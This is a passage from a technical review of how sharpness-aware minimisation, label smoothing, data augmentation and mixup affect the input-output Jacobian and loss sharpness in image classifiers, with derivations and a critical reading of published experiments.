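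Baek and colleagues found the logit effect nearly harmless for images with noisy labels, but it seems to harm language models. In both settings, the useful part of SAM works through the parameter-output Jacobian. This functional path concerns how outputs respond to weights, so none of these results shows that SAM made a language model less sensitive to its input. Because text consists of discrete tokens, an input-output Jacobian would have to use the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model.

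### Flatness penalties and geometric complexity

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, did measure the input-output Jacobian, although they used a penalty closely related to SAM and not SAM itself. Their measure, geometric complexity, is the mean squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian over the training points:

(1/n) · Σ ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖²_F

Here f stands for the logits, so an overconfident softmax can't make the measure look small.

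They added the penalty α‖∇L_B‖² to the loss L_B of each batch. To first order, unnormalised SAM applies this penalty with α = ρ/2. Standard SAM penalises the length of the gradient instead of its square. The two penalties affect the weight update equally when the gradient has length ρ/(2α), which is 0.25 for ρ = 0.05 and α = 0.1. SAM's penalty has the stronger effect when the gradient is shorter than this, so the experiment may understate SAM's effect late in training, when SAM does most of its flattening.

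Dherin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times at each of six values of α from 0 to 0.1, using SGD without momentum or data augmentation. Geometric complexity, measured when test accuracy was highest, fell as α rose. They found the same pattern in fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and in ResNets trained with momentum. With Adam, an adaptive optimiser like AdamW, the results were less clear, though the penalty still lowered geometric complexity for most of training.

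Weight decay, penalties on the spectral norms of the layers and higher learning rates lowered geometric complexity, as flatness penalties did. Mislabelling up to a quarter of the training images lowered it too, so a small Jacobian is not by itself a sign of successful training.

Dherin and colleagues explain the effect in two steps. The squared gradient of a batch contains, for each example and class, the squared error in the predicted probability times the squared length of that logit's weight gradient, plus cross terms between classes and between examples. If the cross terms are small or positive, penalising the squared gradient tends to shrink the parameter-output Jacobian. An inequality like the one in their 2021 paper then bounds the input-output Jacobian in terms of the parameter-output Jacobian, so the penalty tends to shrink both. For networks with several outputs, the bound is looser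 by a factor equal to the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller (ten for CIFAR-10).

Neither step guarantees the result. The penalty can also fall because the prediction errors shrink, even if the parameter-output Jacobian stays large. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the theory, and they make it plausible that SAM has a similar effect on image classifiers.

### Robustness to adversarial examples

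An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. The standard defence, adversarial training, minimises the loss under the worst such alteration:

min over w of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(w; x + δ, y)]

Adversarial training uses SAM's objective but changes the input instead of the weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, investigated whether SAM alone gives some of the same protection. Their intuition comes from a single layer, z = Wx. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the features, while changing the weights by Δ adds Δx, so later layers that tolerate one addition may also tolerate the other.

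In a linear classifier whose inputs contain one robust feature and many weak ones that an attacker can easily reverse, adversarial training multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by η/(η − ε), where η is the average strength of a weak feature and ε is the size of the input change. SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε², where ε is the size of the weight change. For η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1 in both cases, adversarial training doubles the relative weight and SAM raises it by 0.7%.

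The effect in trained networks was much larger than that. The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer residual network on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The attacks' changes to the input were no longer than 32/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
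| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM made the networks more robust without lowering clean accuracy, but it improved robustness much less than adversarial training did. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison on CIFAR-100 is with Adam, which scored only 3.4% under attack. At ρ = 0.4, SAM's gain is 22 points over Adam but 14 over SGD, and that radius is eight times Foret and colleagues' default. On CIFAR-10, other architectures gained less, with attacked accuracy rising from 39.6% to 42.0% in a wide residual network and from 21.3% to 24.2% in a vision transformer. The figures may not be fully reliable, because two of the paper's tables give different AutoAttack results for SAM at ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10 (47.8% and 57.8%).

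SAM did not help with every kind of altered input. On images with fog, snow and other common corruptions, it scored 32.6% at ρ = 0.3, below SGD's 34.9%. A variant of SAM based on adaptive sharpness scored 36.7%.

Robustness to attack is only an indirect sign of a small Jacobian. To first order, an attacker who wants to change the prediction from class y to class j needs an input change of length at least

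(f_y − f_j) / ‖∇ₓ(f_y − f_j)‖

To first order, the smallest input change that flips a prediction is the margin between the two logits divided by the length of the margin's gradient, which comes from the input-output Jacobian. SAM could improve robustness by widening the margin, shrinking the Jacobian or both, and accuracy under attack doesn't distinguish between them. If a network has a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, the required change is 0.5. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases gives a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 8, so the network is just as robust even though its Jacobian is twice as large.

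The formula also holds only close to x, whereas an adversarial attack moves the input a finite distance. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Walter and colleagues, who found that adversarial examples lie in flat regions where the network makes wrong predictions with high confidence. They conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness. A network's output can be stable near an image and near its adversarial copy, yet change abruptly between them.

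The Jacobian is even less relevant to Zhang and colleagues' result for text. They trained a small language model to classify film reviews and attacked it by altering words. SAM reduced the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%. Replacing a word is a large, discrete change, so a derivative gives little information about its effect.

### Direct measurements from 2025 and 2026

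Few recent studies measure this directly, and the clearest example is inconclusive. Nicholson used SAM to train spiking networks on recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of whole frames, and measured, among other diagnostics, the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input on held-out examples. Nicholson describes the results as mixed but gives no figures. Even a clear fall would not by itself have shown that the networks were less sensitive to their inputs, because this gradient also shrinks when the predictions fit better.

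Nicholson also proves an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. The limit depends on the norms of the layers, the steepness of the activation function and the length of the recording, but not on SAM's ρ. It therefore also applies to networks trained without SAM, and SAM can lower it only by reducing the norms of the layers.

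## How do label smoothing, data augmentation and mixup act on the Jacobian and on sharpness?

Label smoothing, data augmentation and mixup can each make the input-output Jacobian smaller, but none of them penalises λmax directly. They change the inputs, labels or both in the training loss, which still depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. The layer rescaling of Dinh and colleagues can therefore raise a ReLU network's λmax without limit at any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, while leaving the modified loss unchanged. This rescaling does change SAM's loss, because SAM evaluates the loss at shifted weights. If the other three methods flatten the loss, they must do so by changing which minimum the optimiser reaches.

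### Label smoothing brings the targets closer together

A network that fits two differently labelled examples has to change its output somewhere between them, and the closer the inputs are, the steeper the change. MacDonald and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the Jacobian norm. Suppose the softmax output on every training example is within a distance e of its target. Then, with high probability over the choice of training set,

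max over i of ‖J(xᵢ)‖ ≥ max over pairs i, j of (‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ − 2e)/‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − V

Two outputs that are each within e of their targets are at least ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ − 2e apart. Dividing this minimum separation by the distance between the inputs gives a minimum average slope along the line joining them, and the Jacobian norm must be at least this large somewhere on the line. That location may not be a training point, so the bound subtracts V, the most that the Jacobian varies within a small ball around any training point. The balls are just large enough to cover the data distribution.

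The bound indicates the direction of the effect but gives no usable number, because MacDonald and colleagues did not estimate V. The proof also requires the line between two inputs to stay inside the balls. This isn't guaranteed for photographs, because the line from a photo of a cat to a photo of a dog passes through blends that look like neither. If all the steep changes happen among these blends, the Jacobian at the training points can be smaller than the bound allows.

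Early in training, e is large and the bound does not constrain the Jacobian. As the fit improves, the lower bound rises, so a network that starts with a small Jacobian has to develop a larger one. MacDonald and colleagues use this argument, together with their ansatz, to explain progressive sharpening, the tendency of λmax to rise during training.

Label smoothing reduces the lower bound on the Jacobian norm by bringing the training targets closer together. Two different one-hot labels are √2 apart. Smoothing multiplies both by 1 − α and adds the same α/K to every class, which cancels in the difference, so the distance becomes (1 − α)√2. This is 1.41 without smoothing, 0.71 at α = 0.5 and 0.35 at α = 0.75. If the cross-entropy on every example is within 0.005 of its minimum, e is at most 0.1, and the numerator of the bound is 1.21 without smoothing, 0.51 at α = 0.5 and 0.15 at α = 0.75. The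 lower bound therefore allows a smaller Jacobian with smoothing but doesn't guarantee one.

MacDonald and colleagues tested the prediction by training VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. They used label smoothing of α = 0, 0.5 and 0.75 at each of three learning rates, with five runs per setting. They stopped the unsmoothed networks at 99% accuracy and trained the smoothed ones for the same number of steps. For both networks at every learning rate, more smoothing went with less growth in both the softmax Jacobian norm and λmax.

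The learning rate probably narrowed the gap in λmax. On a quadratic with curvature a, each gradient step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, so the steps diverge once a exceeds 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that λmax typically rises to about 2/η and then stays close to that value. At the highest learning rate in the smoothing experiment, 0.08, 2/η is 25, so an unsmoothed network whose λmax reached 25 could not sharpen much further.

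### Why the effect on sharpness reverses

In longer training, label smoothing gave a flatter loss at the start but a sharper one at the end. MacDonald and colleagues also trained VGG11 with SGD in batches of 128, using several degrees of smoothing. During the first epoch, smoothing again slowed the growth of both sharpness and the Jacobian norm. After 90 epochs, λmax had collapsed in the unsmoothed network, as described earlier, but had levelled off above zero in the smoothed networks.

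This happens because the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the logits vanishes as predictions become confident. That curvature is p(1 − p) with two classes and the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ with more, where p lists the predicted probabilities. Once the network classifies an example correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up the last layer. Doubling that layer's weights might raise a two-class logit from 5 to 10, which divides p(1 − p) by about 146. The squared derivatives of the logit with respect to the weights grow at most fourfold, so this example's contribution to the Gauss-Newton matrix shrinks at least 36-fold.

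Cohen and colleagues measured each part of this process in a network trained to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. Late in training, the logits of correctly classified examples kept growing and p(1 − p) kept falling. The largest eigenvalue of PᵀP, where P is the parameter-output Jacobian, rose throughout, so the outputs became more sensitive to the weights. But the fall in p(1 − p) outweighed the growth in P at the end of training, so λmax fell and the loss became flatter. The same happened with all ten classes.

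With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest at finite logits, where the predicted probabilities equal the smoothed labels. The largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ at that point is α(1 − α + α/K). For ten classes:

| α | Distance between targets | Label of the correct class | Largest curvature of the cost at a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.275 |
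| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.244 |

Label smoothing therefore has two opposing effects on λmax. It tends to lower λmax by reducing the steepness that the network needs, and tends to raise it by keeping the loss curved. Early in training, no network is confident, so only the reduced steepness matters. Late in training, the curvature determines the net effect.

In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a proof of the late-training result. As the predictions approach one-hot labels, λmax goes to zero, provided that P and the network's second derivatives stay bounded. They argue that with smoothed labels, λmax stays above zero as long as P does not vanish. Their inequality uses the largest singular value of P where it needs the smallest. A nonzero P is not enough, because weight changes might only add the same constant to every logit, which changes the outputs but not the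 loss. The conclusion still holds if small weight changes can alter the differences between logits.

The two-weight network shows both effects with a logistic loss, a single example x = 1 and α = 0.1. Smoothing changes the label from 1 to 0.95, and the loss is lowest when w₁w₂ = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. At that product,

λmax = 0.0475·(w₁² + w₂²) ≥ 0.28

Without label smoothing, the product, which equals the logit Jacobian, grows without limit, while λmax in a balanced network falls to zero. In this example, smoothing caps the logit Jacobian at 2.94 and keeps λmax from falling below 0.28. It sets no upper limit on λmax, because the weights can still be unbalanced.

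A result by Wen and colleagues generalises this. When a network can fit its data perfectly, two-class label smoothing has the same minima as a squared-loss problem with finite targets, and the same minima are flattest in both. The smoothed loss is equally low at all of them, so it does not favour the flattest.

Two other results are related to flatness, but neither shows that ordinary label smoothing flattens the loss. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) proves that smoothing lowers the condition numbers of two partial Hessians, one for the last layer's weights and one for the features that enter it, and uses this to explain faster convergence. A condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, so it can fall while λmax rises. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) establishes a preference for flat minima, but for a version of label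 smoothing that flips labels at random during training. The flips add gradient noise, which produces the flattening. Ordinary label smoothing uses the averaged label and adds no such noise.

### Input noise is a penalty on the Jacobian

The simplest form of data augmentation adds random noise to each input. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that this is nearly the same as penalising the Jacobian. Let ξ be small noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each input coordinate, independent between coordinates. To second order, output k of the network becomes

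fₖ(x + ξ) ≈ fₖ(x) + ∇fₖ·ξ + ½ ξᵀ(∇²fₖ)ξ

Substitute this into the squared loss ‖f(x + ξ) − y‖² and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of ξ vanish, because the noise has mean zero. The products ξᵢξⱼ average to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise, which leaves

‖f(x) − y‖² + σ²·‖J(x)‖²_F + σ²·Σₖ (fₖ(x) − yₖ)·tr(∇²fₖ)

The middle term is σ² times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The last term multiplies the network's error by its curvature with respect to the input. It can be negative, so it is not a true penalty, and minimising it directly could drive the loss down without limit.

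Bishop showed that the curvature term drops out at the minimum, leaving the Jacobian penalty. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best output at x is the average target for that x, apart from a correction of order σ². The errors at that x then average to nearly zero, and the curvature term shrinks to order σ⁴.

For cross-entropy with a logistic output, the same argument gives a penalty of

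(σ²/2)·p(1 − p)·‖∇a‖²

where a is the logit. The factor p(1 − p) is the one that makes λmax collapse, so the penalty also fades as the network becomes confident. Under cross-entropy, noise restrains the logit Jacobian mainly at examples whose predictions are still uncertain.

A small average Jacobian doesn't guarantee a sensible function between the training points either. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, 2026) describes models outside deep learning that can fit their data perfectly even though the squared Jacobian norm, integrated over the whole input space, is exponentially small.

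In the two-weight network, noise with σ = 0.1 lowers the best product w₁w₂ from 1 to 1/(1 + σ²) ≈ 0.990, which reduces the Jacobian by 1%. Balanced and unbalanced weights with this product have the same noisy loss, so the noise penalty, unlike SAM, does not reduce the imbalance.

### How far this extends to crops and flips

The standard CIFAR augmentation is not small independent noise. A crop can shift the image by up to four pixels in each direction, and a flip changes most of the pixels at once. A more general version of the calculation still applies to small shifts. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, derive a second-order expansion for random changes with any covariance Σ. When the label stays fixed, the Jacobian penalty under squared loss becomes

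tr(J Σ Jᵀ)

which is the average squared length of Jδ over the random changes δ, measured from the average altered image. Independent noise has Σ = σ²I and gives Bishop's penalty. A set of crops has a Σ concentrated in the directions in which shifting moves the picture, so it penalises the network's response to shifts.

Those directions make up a small share of the input space. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. The crop has 81 possible positions, so crop and flip together give 162 versions of each image. Their deviations from the average span at most 161 directions, about 5% of the total. The Jacobian could remain large in the other 95%, and the spectral norm depends only on the direction in which the Jacobian is largest. Augmentation may still shrink the whole Jacobian, since the same weights determine it in every direction, but the penalty doesn't require this.

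The expansion is of little use for flips, because an image and its mirror image are far apart, and giving both the same label does not constrain the slope at either. Augmentation can even require a steeper function. If the network fits both the originals and the altered copies, the lower bound on the Jacobian includes more pairs of examples. The extra pairs cannot lower the largest fraction in the bound, but they can raise it, because two copies with different labels may lie closer together than any two originals.

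The effect of augmentation on λmax is just as uncertain. Augmentation makes the training set harder to fit, so it may keep predictions less confident. This would preserve the curvature of the cross-entropy and leave the minimum sharper, as weight decay does.

### Mixup pulls the Jacobian towards a linear model

Carratino and colleagues show that mixup is exactly equivalent to training on shrunken examples with random perturbations. In any blend, we can treat the image with the larger share as the main one, so the other image's share θ lies between 0 and ½. Let θ̄ be the average share. On average, blending moves both the main image and its label a fraction θ̄ of the way towards the training set's mean image and mean label:

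x̃ = x + θ̄·(x̄ − x) and ỹ = y + θ̄·(ȳ − y)

At β = 1, θ̄ is 0.25. If all classes are equally common, the mean label is uniform, and mixup includes label smoothing with α = 0.25. Label smoothing alone reduces the lower bound on the Jacobian norm, but the smoothing in mixup doesn't have this effect because mixup moves the inputs closer together by the same factor as the targets.

Each individual blend deviates from these averages by some δ in the input and some τ in the label. The two deviations are correlated, since an image with more dog in it also has a label with more dog in it. For squared loss, the first-order change in the error is Jδ − τ, and the average of its squared length is smallest when J predicts the label's deviation from the input's deviation as well as any linear map can. Calling that best linear map J*, the expansion to second order is

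½‖f(x̃) − ỹ‖² + ½·E‖(J − J*)δ‖² + ½·Σₖ (fₖ(x̃) − ỹₖ)·E[δᵀ(∇²fₖ)δ] + constant

averaged over the training examples, where J and ∇²fₖ are the derivatives at x̃ and E is the average over blends. The term in J is a penalty on input gradients, and the sum over k involves the network's curvature with respect to its input. If mixup blended the images but left the labels alone, τ and J* would be zero, and the ordinary Jacobian penalty would return. Because mixup also blends the labels, it pulls the Jacobian towards J* and not towards zero.

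For example, if the inputs 1 and −1 have targets 1 and −1, every blend has an input equal to its target. The function f(x) = x then fits every blend perfectly, so mixup leaves the Jacobian at 1, whereas input noise would shrink it. The balanced and lopsided two-weight networks both compute this function, so mixup does not favour the flatter one. Carratino and colleagues prove more generally that mixup does not change the solution of linear least-squares regression. Mixup can therefore reduce the Jacobian only where the function is steeper than a linear fit.

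The expansion assumes small deviations, but at β = 1 the other image can make up as much as half of the blend. To check whether the approximation still describes mixup, Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the approximate loss for CIFAR-10. Training and test results closely followed those of real mixup. They left out the curvature term because it made training unstable, so the check supports the Jacobian term more than the full formula. Networks trained with real mixup also had lower values of the regularisation terms than networks trained without it.

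For cross-entropy, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ weights the Jacobian term. This matrix approaches zero as predictions become confident, which would remove the penalty on the Jacobian. The label smoothing in mixup keeps predictions from becoming that confident, so the penalty remains. Carratino and colleagues suggest that this is why blending only the inputs works poorly.

### A second expansion, around the original images

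*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) expands the same loss around the unshrunken images. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so a label of "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog" has the same average effect as the label "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. Mixup is therefore equivalent to blending a second image into each training image while keeping the first image's label unchanged, with the shares drawn from a different distribution. At β = 1, the second image's share has mean 1/3 and mean square 1/6.

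For two classes with a label y of 0 or 1 and a logit f, the extra terms for one example are:

- a slope term, (1/3)·(p − y)·∇f·(x̄ − x);
- a squared-slope term, (1/12)·p(1 − p)·E[(∇f·(x′ − x))²];
- a curvature term, (1/12)·(p − y)·E[(x′ − x)ᵀ(∇²f)(x′ − x)].

Here x′ is a random training image. The squared-slope term is the closest to a Jacobian penalty. It penalises rapid changes in the logit as the input moves towards other training images, and it has no effect in directions along which the training images do not differ.

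On its own, the squared-slope term would make mixup a plain Jacobian penalty, not the pull towards a linear model that Carratino and colleagues describe. The slope term accounts for the difference. *MixupE* (2022) points out that this term can be negative, in which case mixup rewards a steeper function. In linear regression with squared loss, this reward exactly balances the squared-slope penalty at the least-squares solution, so mixup leaves the Jacobian unchanged.

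Zhang and colleagues found that the approximate mixup loss stayed close to the real one for logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network. They tested this on two-moons, a toy dataset with two input coordinates, which is weaker support than a test on images. They also proved that, for logistic regression, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as a second-order approximation of the loss under small adversarial attacks. This guarantee may cover only tiny attacks. At β = 1, the attack size it covers is at most a third of the input's length times the cosine of the angle between the input and the weight vector, so a cosine of 0.01 limits it to about 0.3% of the input's length.

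Neither expansion contains a derivative with respect to the weights, so neither gives mixup a direct way to lower λmax. Its built-in label smoothing may raise λmax at the end of training. With ten classes and α = 0.25, the largest curvature of the cost function at a perfect fit is 0.19, compared with zero for one-hot labels. Carratino and colleagues found that LeNet made even less confident predictions with mixup than with label smoothing, which is consistent with this effect. Li and Tang (2023), in *G-Mix*, regard mixup and SAM as compatible because mixup changes the data and SAM perturbs the weights, and they apply SAM to the mixup loss.

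## What happened when the four methods were compared in one experiment?

MacDonald and colleagues trained image classifiers with SAM, label smoothing, data augmentation and mixup, each on its own, then measured the Jacobian norm and λmax at the end of training. Increasing the strength of any of the four methods reduced the Jacobian norm, at least at first, but only SAM also reduced λmax. The Jacobian norm followed the generalisation gap more closely than λmax did.

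### The design

MacDonald and colleagues trained two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without batch normalisation, which gives eight settings. Each network has roughly ten million weights. VGG11 is a plain stack of convolutional layers, while ResNet18 has skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output.

Every run lasted 90 epochs, with batches of 128 images and a momentum of 0.9, which carries nine tenths of the previous update into the next. The learning rate started at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0 and fell by a factor of ten after epoch 50 and again after epoch 80. All runs used cross-entropy loss, with a weight decay of 0.0005 to keep λmax from collapsing, so the findings about λmax apply only to networks trained with weight decay.

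Each sweep varied the strength of one method and left out the other three. The sweeps of SAM, label smoothing and mixup therefore included no crops or flips, although most people who train on CIFAR use them.

| Method | Strength | Range | Effect of the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | α | 0 to about 0.8 | With ten classes, the correct class keeps only 0.28 of the label |
| Mixup | β | 0 to 2 | 69% of blends contain at least a quarter of each image |
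| Data augmentation | p | 0 to 1 | Every image goes through the random crop and flip |
| SAM | ρ | 0 to 0.2 | The search radius is four times Foret and colleagues' default |

At the end of training, MacDonald and colleagues estimated λmax and the Jacobian norm on 1,000 random training images. A sample of this size tends to overstate λmax for all four methods, because its steepest direction is partly specific to those images. The researchers made these measurements, and those of the training loss and generalisation gap, on clean images without crops, flips or blends, even if the network had trained on altered ones. However, they treated label smoothing as part of the loss function and kept it when measuring the loss and λmax.

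When measuring the Hessian, the researchers let batch normalisation use the statistics of the current batch, as it does in training. For the Jacobian, they fixed those statistics so that the output for each image depended on that image alone, and found that this made a negligible difference to the Jacobian norm.

These plots probably show the norm of the logits' Jacobian. In the same paper's runs without weight decay, the plotted norm stayed large while λmax collapsed, whereas the norm of the softmax outputs' Jacobian would have collapsed too.

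### Results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10

The paper's main plot shows results for ResNet18 with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, with five trials per setting. MacDonald and colleagues present the results as curves, without tables or correlation coefficients, so exact values are not available. The ranges below run from the first to the last label on each plot's axis. They cover all strengths and learning rates, and the data can extend slightly past the last label.

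| Method | Jacobian norm | λmax | Generalisation gap | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0–60 | 0.1–100 | 0–1.25 | 50–90% |
| Mixup | 20–80 | 0.1–100 | 0.25–1.25 | 70–90% |
| Data augmentation | 20–70 | 0.1–100 | 0.25–1.25 | 70–95% |
| SAM | 20–60 | 0.1–10 | 0–1.25 | 65–90% |

λmax varies by a factor of hundreds or more within each row, and much of that is probably due to the learning rate. For full-batch gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, steps become unstable once λmax exceeds about 3.8/η. That limit is 3,800 at a learning rate of 0.001 but only 3.8 at a learning rate of 1.0. It rises tenfold each time the learning rate drops, but by then the network has spent 50 epochs under the stricter limit. A low λmax in the table therefore need not come from the regulariser.

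The upper ends of the λmax ranges suggest that label smoothing, mixup and augmentation made the loss sharper in some runs than ordinary training did. All four sweeps should start from the same unregularised networks, yet the axis for SAM ends below 100 and the others reach it. In five of the eight settings, the last label on SAM's λmax axis is at most a tenth of the last label on any of the other three. The axes don't show how large the increase was, because λmax might have risen only from just below 100 to just above it.

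Data augmentation achieved the highest accuracy, about 95%, while the best runs with each of the other methods were nearer 90%. But its generalisation gap never fell much below 0.25, whereas strong label smoothing and strong SAM brought the gap close to zero. Augmentation also gave the same network its highest accuracy on CIFAR-100, about 70% compared with about 60% for the other methods. The gap is therefore a poor guide to which method produces the best classifier.

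### Label smoothing changes what the loss measures

As α increased, the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap both fell towards zero, but λmax did not. Label smoothing would shrink the Jacobian norm and the gap even if the network kept making the same mistakes, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that the gap depends on the Jacobian and not on sharpness.

With K classes, a network fits smoothed labels perfectly when the logit of the correct class exceeds each of the others by

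ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

Suppose the network predicts with the same confidence on a test image but picks the wrong class. Its loss on that image then exceeds the loss on a correctly classified one by (1 − α) times this difference. For ten classes:

| α | Difference between logits | Extra loss from one mistake | Gap if 15% of test images are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.51 | 4.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
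| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Between α = 0.1 and α = 0.8, the gap falls by a factor of 16 with no change in accuracy. If the network computes the same function on a smaller scale, its logit Jacobian falls by 72%. Real networks are less confident on test images than this calculation assumes, but the direction of the effect is the same. Part of the close match between the Jacobian and the gap must therefore come from the scale of the outputs.

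Validation accuracy, which doesn't have this problem, dropped to around 50% in some label-smoothing runs, lower than in any run with the other three methods. Those runs probably used strong smoothing, because the other sweeps also include ordinary training and none of their runs did that badly. A network can therefore have almost no gap and a very small Jacobian norm but still classify poorly.

The comparison measures λmax only at the end of training, after the early flattening effect of label smoothing has reversed. It also computes λmax from the smoothed loss, which changes with α. Using one-hot labels would have made λmax easier to compare across the sweep, but λmax would then no longer have measured the sharpness of the loss that the network was minimising.

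### Where the Jacobian rises again

Mild augmentation and mild mixup lowered the Jacobian norm, but the norm gradually rose again as either method was made stronger. The generalisation gap did not rise with it. This is the clearest exception to the pattern in the main plot, where the two quantities move together.

MacDonald and colleagues attribute at least some of the rise to how they measured the Jacobian. They measured it only on clean images, and the network sees fewer of these in training as the method gets stronger. They argue that training then does less to keep the Jacobian small on clean images.

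Clean images become rare as p and β increase. Only one of the 162 crop-and-flip versions of an image is the original. At p = 0.5, the network trains on each image unaltered in about 45 of the 90 epochs. At p = 1, it typically trains on the unaltered image once or not at all. In mixup with β = 0.1, one image makes up at least 95% of the blend about three quarters of the time. This happens only 10% of the time at β = 1 and 1.5% at β = 2.

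The explanation is more convincing for mixup than for augmentation. A clean image lies at the end of every line of blends that includes it, and strong mixup mostly trains the network nearer the middle of those lines, where the slope could well differ from the slope at the ends. With augmentation at p = 1, the clean image is the centred, unflipped version, which is as rare as any other version. The Jacobian would therefore probably have been about as large at cropped and flipped copies.

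If so, strong augmentation does make the function steeper around its training examples. This is possible in theory, because altered copies with different labels can lie closer together than the originals. The CIFAR-100 plots for ResNet18 without batch normalisation give some support, since the Jacobian axis extends to 250 for augmentation and to 100 for the other methods. All the sweeps share the same baseline, so augmentation apparently more than doubled the Jacobian norm of ordinary training in at least one case. However, a wide error band or an unstable run could also have stretched the axis.

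Measuring the Jacobian at altered copies as well as clean images would distinguish between these explanations. MacDonald and colleagues did not report that measurement.

### SAM lowers both quantities

As ρ increased, λmax, the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap all fell. MacDonald and colleagues conclude that making the Hessian small enough appears to shrink the Jacobian too, but that the Jacobian can be small even when the Hessian is large. The two-weight network has the same one-way relationship.

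The experiment fits this account but doesn't establish that the flatter loss caused the smaller Jacobian, because increasing ρ also changes other things about the network. For example, Baek and colleagues found that SAM shrinks the last-layer weights and the final features, and either change could reduce the Jacobian independently of λmax. To isolate the effect of flatness, researchers would need networks that were trained in different ways but have the same λmax.

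A second difficulty is that λmax depends on the size of the weights. Doubling the weights just before a batch normalisation layer leaves the output unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to those weights by four. A training method that produces larger weights can therefore lower λmax without changing the function, and Chen, Hsieh and Gong found larger weights after SAM training on ImageNet. The comparison does not plot weight size for any of the methods. The runs without batch normalisation avoid this particular problem, but scaling one layer up and the next down can still change λmax in those networks.

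SAM's strongest settings also seem to have regularised the network too much. The clean training loss reached about 0.8 in some SAM runs, compared with at most about 0.3 in the augmentation sweep, which includes ordinary training. Accuracy fell to around 65%. Some of the reduction in the gap at large ρ therefore came from fitting the training data less well. This also affects the comparison with λmax, because a network that barely fits its data may have a small gap, a small Jacobian and a flat loss for unrelated reasons.

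SAM's usual effect on the Jacobian norm may not hold on CIFAR-100. For ResNet18 with batch normalisation, the Jacobian-norm axis on SAM's plot extends to 200, while the axes for the other methods end at 150 or 160. SAM may have increased the norm above that of ordinary training at some combination of ρ and learning rate. As with augmentation, the longer axis could instead reflect variation between trials.

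### Failed runs in the other settings

MacDonald and colleagues report that the Jacobian norm correlated with the generalisation gap in all eight settings, whereas λmax often did not. The evidence is weaker in some settings because some networks failed to train.

Some of the VGG11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation seem to have learned very little. The accuracy axes for label smoothing, mixup and SAM go down to 20%, and guessing would give 10%. Training loss reached at least about 2.0 with mixup and SAM, close to the ln 10 ≈ 2.30 of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. These failures probably happened at a learning rate of 1.0, because the augmentation plot leaves out that rate and its accuracy never falls much below 75%.

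A network that failed to train responds very little to its input, so its Jacobian norm is close to zero. It also does equally badly on training and test images, so its generalisation gap is close to zero too. A few such runs can make the two quantities look strongly related even if they are unrelated among the networks that trained successfully. Failed runs can also have a very small λmax. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-100, the λmax axis for mixup goes down to 10⁻¹⁸. Failed runs could therefore exaggerate the correlation with the generalisation gap for both the Jacobian norm and λmax, and they don't obviously favour the Jacobian norm.

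Most of the other settings also include runs with accuracy close to chance. ResNet18 with batch normalisation has no such runs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so its plots are the most reliable for comparing the methods. They support the main finding about λmax, but they also show the rise in the Jacobian norm under strong mixup and augmentation, and the possible exception for SAM on CIFAR-100.

### Why the experiment gives no ranking

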